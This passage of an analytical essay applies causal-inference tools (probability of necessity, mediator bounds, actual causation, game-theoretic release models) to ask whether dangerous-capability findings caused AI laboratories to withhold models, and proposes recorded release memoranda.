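The assumption is doubtful for AI laboratories. If a company finds that a model is good at discovering software flaws, it has a reason to give the model to the people who maintain the software. Without that finding, it might have kept an expensive model for its own researchers. A precise finding can also speed up a launch because the safeguards team knows what to block, while a team with only a vague worry might go on testing for months.

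If monotonicity fails, however, the probability of necessity is higher than the lower bound. Suppose a finding would cause the release of 5 of the 100 models. Then it must account for 45 of the 60 withheld models, and the probability of necessity rises from 0.67 to 0.75. Someone who wants a cautious estimate can therefore use the lower bound without deciding whether monotonicity holds.

Confounding is a worse problem, because it can make the lower bound too high. The most capable models are more likely both to alarm testers and to need scarce processors. Suppose companies would have withheld 40% of the models with findings even without the findings, instead of the 20% we see among other models. The lower bound is then (0.60 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.33.

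An experiment can sometimes reveal how large this problem is. In Tian and Pearl's invented example, a drug causes every death among the patients who choose to take it, although it looks almost harmless in a randomized experiment. In the experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 in 1,000 of those not given it. When patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Half of all patients choose the drug, so the non-users who die make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients. The experiment shows that the same share would die if nobody took the drug, so none of the users who died would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. No AI company will hand out alarming test results at random, so investigators of release decisions have only the ordinary records.

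Those records are also too few for a precise estimate. In the ten decisions compared earlier, developers withheld all four models with a reported danger and two of the six without one. Putting these shares into the formula gives a single value of 0.67 for the probability of necessity, because the two bounds are equal when every model with a reported danger was withheld. If we code Fable 5 as having a reported danger, the result becomes a range of 0.50 to 0.75. Allowing for sampling error would widen it much further.

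The formula also allows only two outcomes, but a company can release a model to everyone, to selected users or to nobody. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for causes and outcomes with more than two values. These bounds could apply to the chance that a company restricted a model because of a finding and would otherwise have sold it to everyone, but they would require even more data.

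### How much do the steps in between reveal?

An investigator who traces a decision also learns what happened between the finding and the outcome, such as whether the testers wrote to the chief executive. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, calculated how far such evidence can narrow the bounds. They assumed nearly ideal conditions: the cause acts only through a known chain of steps, the investigator knows how strongly each step affects the next, and there is no confounding. The probability that the first event caused the last is then the product of the probabilities that each observed step caused the next.

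In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, so the probability that it helped her is between 0.5 and 1. The medicine might work through a long chain of steps, each affecting the next in the same way. Even if we then observe that every step occurred in Ann's case, the range narrows only to between 0.58 and 1. The next table applies their formulas to the examples about withholding.

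| Evidence | 60% and 20% withheld | 60% and 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finding and the decision | 0.67 to 1 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Every step of a very long uniform chain | 0.74 to 1 | 0.28 to 0.77 |
| The chain that raises the lower bound most | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The chain in the last row needs only one intermediate step. Suppose a safety committee can order a hold only after a risk finding, and a hold always stops the launch. If we know the committee ordered a hold, the probability of necessity in the first example is exactly 0.80, because 20% of models would have stayed inside the company for other reasons, and knowing about the hold doesn't help us determine whether this model was one of them.

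Evidence that a step did not happen can be much stronger. If a finding can stop a launch only by leading the committee to order a hold, and the committee never ordered one, the finding didn't cause the withholding. Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests. Their limit applies to evidence that the steps occurred, so other kinds of evidence could still provide a smoking gun. For example, a message in which the chief executive writes that only the break-ins are preventing a Monday launch is evidence about what the company would otherwise have done.

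Their results also suggest which steps are most worth investigating. In another example, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and the first and last have fallen. Finding that the second domino fell raises the lower bound only from 0.461 to 0.463, because we already expected it to fall. Finding that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. The steps at a laboratory are less uniform than dominoes, but the point still applies to some extent. Testers almost always report a serious finding to their manager, so proof that they did adds little, while proof that the head of safety then recommended a delay adds more.

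Learning about the circumstances usually helps more than learning about the steps. Suppose companies have enough processors for half of all launches, whether or not there is a finding. With enough processors, they withhold 60% of models after a finding and none without one. With too few, they withhold 60% after a finding and 40% without one. The overall shares are still 60% and 20%. But if we learn that a company had enough processors when it withheld a model after a finding, the probability of necessity is exactly 1, because nothing else would have stopped the launch. A capacity report from Anthropic dated April 2026 could help more than several more memos about how alarming Mythos was.

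### Combining one case with many

Most investigators have some details about one case and rough information about others. Humphreys and Jacobs's *Causal models for qualitative and mixed methods inference* describes how to use both. The investigator draws a diagram of which factors affect which, then assigns a share of cases to each possible response, as in the table of 100 models. A clue from the case then changes the odds between the responses that fit what happened.

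In the first column, the finding made the difference for 40 of the 60 withheld models, and the companies would have withheld the other 20 anyway. Suppose that after a finding, companies move engineers to safeguards for 90% of the 40 and 30% of the 20, which is 36 models and 6. If we learn that a company moved its engineers, the probability that the finding made the difference then rises from 67% to 36/42, or 86%.

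The same clue can support the opposite conclusion under a different causal theory. Companies may move engineers to safeguards mainly when a lack of processors has already stopped the launch and the engineers have time to spare. If we swap the two percentages, the clue fits 12 models of one kind and 18 of the other, and the probability falls to 40%. Humphreys and Jacobs accept that process tracing always depends on theory in this way.

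Data from other cases can replace some of the guesses. *Process Tracing Applications*, a chapter of Humphreys and Jacobs's book *Integrated Inferences*, starts with assumed shares for each type, while a later chapter uses models informed by data from many cases. Records of 50 launches might show how often companies moved engineers when processors were short, but not which companies would have released their models without a finding. The investigator needs assumptions about the causal structure to infer that. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) examines how much an incomplete diagram of that structure can tighten the bounds.

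### When two reasons are each enough

Suppose a company's testers report that a model can break into banks, and at the same meeting its infrastructure team reports that there are too few processors to serve the public. Either problem alone would be enough to stop the launch, so if one had been absent, the company would still have withheld the model because of the other. If a cause must be something without which the outcome would not have happened, then neither problem caused the decision, which is absurd.

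This is overdetermination. In a related case, pre-emption, one cause acts first and prevents another from acting. Suppose the safety committee meets on Monday and stops the launch because of the finding. The infrastructure team would have stopped it at a review on Thursday, but the company cancels that review because the launch has already been stopped. The finding clearly caused the decision, but without it the company would still have withheld the model by the end of the week.

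Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probability of necessity is too crude for decisions with several stages, and that a definition of causation has to take account of the process between cause and effect. Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed such a definition, which they called actual cause. In the version Halpern published in 2015, a fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

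- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- If we hold some other facts as they really were, changing this fact would have changed the outcome.
- No smaller part of the set would meet the second condition.

In the pre-emption case, the infrastructure team never held its review, so it never stopped the launch. If we hold fixed that it didn't stop the launch and remove the finding, the safety committee has no objection and the company releases the model. The finding is therefore an actual cause. The shortage isn't, because the safety committee had already stopped the launch, and removing the shortage changes nothing whichever facts we hold fixed.

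When both teams object at the same meeting, removing only one problem would not lead to a release, but removing both would. The finding and the shortage together are therefore the actual cause, and each is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier version, published in 2005, counts each as a cause by itself, because it sometimes allows us to hold other facts at values they didn't have. Both versions match the common-sense view that the two problems were responsible.

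The answer depends on which facts the investigator includes. An investigator who records only the finding, the shortage and the absence of a launch will treat the pre-emption case as overdetermination, because the model omits the cancelled review. For Mythos, it would matter whether Anthropic's infrastructure team had ruled out a public launch in April or nobody had asked the team.

Identifying the actual cause also serves a different purpose from the simple counterfactual test. In the pre-emption case, the danger caused the decision, but even without it the public would not have had the model on Friday. A historian of the company would want to know the first fact, while a legislator who wonders whether safety testing keeps dangerous models off the market would care more about the second. The answer to the legislator's question can change with time. If new processors arrive in May and the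 safeguards are ready only in June, the danger makes no difference to public access in April but does in May.

### Can a formal model supply the missing decision?

A different approach is to calculate what a laboratory would have chosen. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat release as a game. The laboratory decides how many weeks only defenders will have a new model. Defenders then try to find, patch and test software flaws before attackers can exploit them. The laboratory's payoff is

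payoff = defenders' welfare − cost of each week's delay × number of weeks

Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, use benchmark results to estimate how often each side would succeed at each step. For the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of early access if there were two flaws to fix, and 12 weeks if there was one. When they varied the experts' estimates at random in the one-flaw version, giving defenders early access was still best in 95% of 150 trials.

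This resembles Project Glasswing, and Landolt and colleagues say their model offers a "structural interpretation" of such programmes. But in their payoff formula they assume that the laboratory values defenders' welfare, which the critics of Anthropic's account dispute. A company short of processors might also have begun with a small group of users. The resemblance therefore can't show which motive Anthropic had.

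The number of weeks is no more certain. Landolt and colleagues couldn't base the cost of delay on public data, so they tried a range of values. Giving defenders early access remained the best choice throughout that range, but the best length of early access changed with the cost. Anthropic released Fable 5 after 63 days with the cybersecurity abilities blocked. The laboratory in the game can't block abilities and can only choose when attackers receive the full model. Landolt and colleagues leave security guardrails to future work.

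*Who Does Withholding Delay?* mostly ranks policies by their value to society, and warns that a laboratory's own ranking may be different. It gives a separate formula for a private laboratory, which maximises

U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the harm to everyone, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory counts as its own loss. Suppose a release would bring 2 units of extra profit and cause 10 units of harm. A laboratory with χ = 0.3 withholds the model, because it counts 3 units of harm against 2 of profit. A laboratory with χ = 0.1 releases it. If there had been no danger, both would have released it. But if processors are so scarce that a release would reduce profit by 1 unit, both would withhold it with or without the danger.

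The formula thus gives a clear counterfactual for each imaginary laboratory, but we can't use it to tell which one matches Anthropic or OpenAI. We could try to estimate χ from a company's past decisions, but each decision shows only that χ was above or below some level, and only if we already know the profit and the harm the company expected. The estimate would also be circular if it included the decision we want to explain.

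Formal models still help researchers decide which facts to look for. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, defenders get a shorter period of exclusive access as delaying general release becomes more expensive. If Anthropic's internal forecasts showed the cost of delay rising sharply after a rival's launch, but the planned date for general release didn't change, the model would describe Anthropic poorly.

### Writing down what would change the decision

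*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also proposes that developers write a release memorandum. The memorandum would state the period the decision covers and the groups it affects, estimate each group's chance of having the capability with and without a release, give the evidence for those estimates, and define what would reopen the decision. The paper suggests reviewing the decision if a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, running such models becomes much cheaper, people are seen removing the safeguards, or promised protections fail to appear.

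The proposal is meant to improve release decisions, but it would also help to explain them. A company that states what would reopen a decision is recording a counterfactual in advance, and outsiders can see what it does if those conditions later occur. For that purpose, the memorandum should also list internal obstacles, such as a shortage of processors. Suppose a company writes that it is withholding a model because its safeguards fail too often and it has too few processors. One of these problems will probably end before the other, and outsiders can then see whether the company releases the model.

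| What changes first | If the company releases the model | If it keeps waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards pass, but processors are still scarce | The shortage was not enough to prevent a release | The shortage, or something not listed, was enough |
| Processors arrive, but the safeguards still fail | The danger was not enough to prevent a release | The danger, or something not listed, was enough |

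A memorandum listing the conditions for reopening a decision would check the counterfactual only in part. It would lead to evidence about what the company chooses at a later date, when a rival may have launched a similar model or the shortage may have eased. The company might list flattering conditions and leave out commercial ones, particularly if it expected to publish the memorandum. It could also decide for itself when the safeguards had passed, and a promise to reopen the decision would commit it only to discussing the matter again.

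The company could remedy some of these weaknesses. It could state its conditions as numbers, such as the share of test attacks that the safeguards must stop, and give a dated copy to an outside auditor before anyone knows which condition will be met first. The heads of research, safety, infrastructure and sales could each record separately whether they would release the model that day and what would change their minds.

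*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for release decisions to be recorded as they are made, because otherwise nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never protected anyone. If companies kept these records for every model, including those they released despite a serious finding, investigators could also replace invented figures such as 60% and 20% with real ones.
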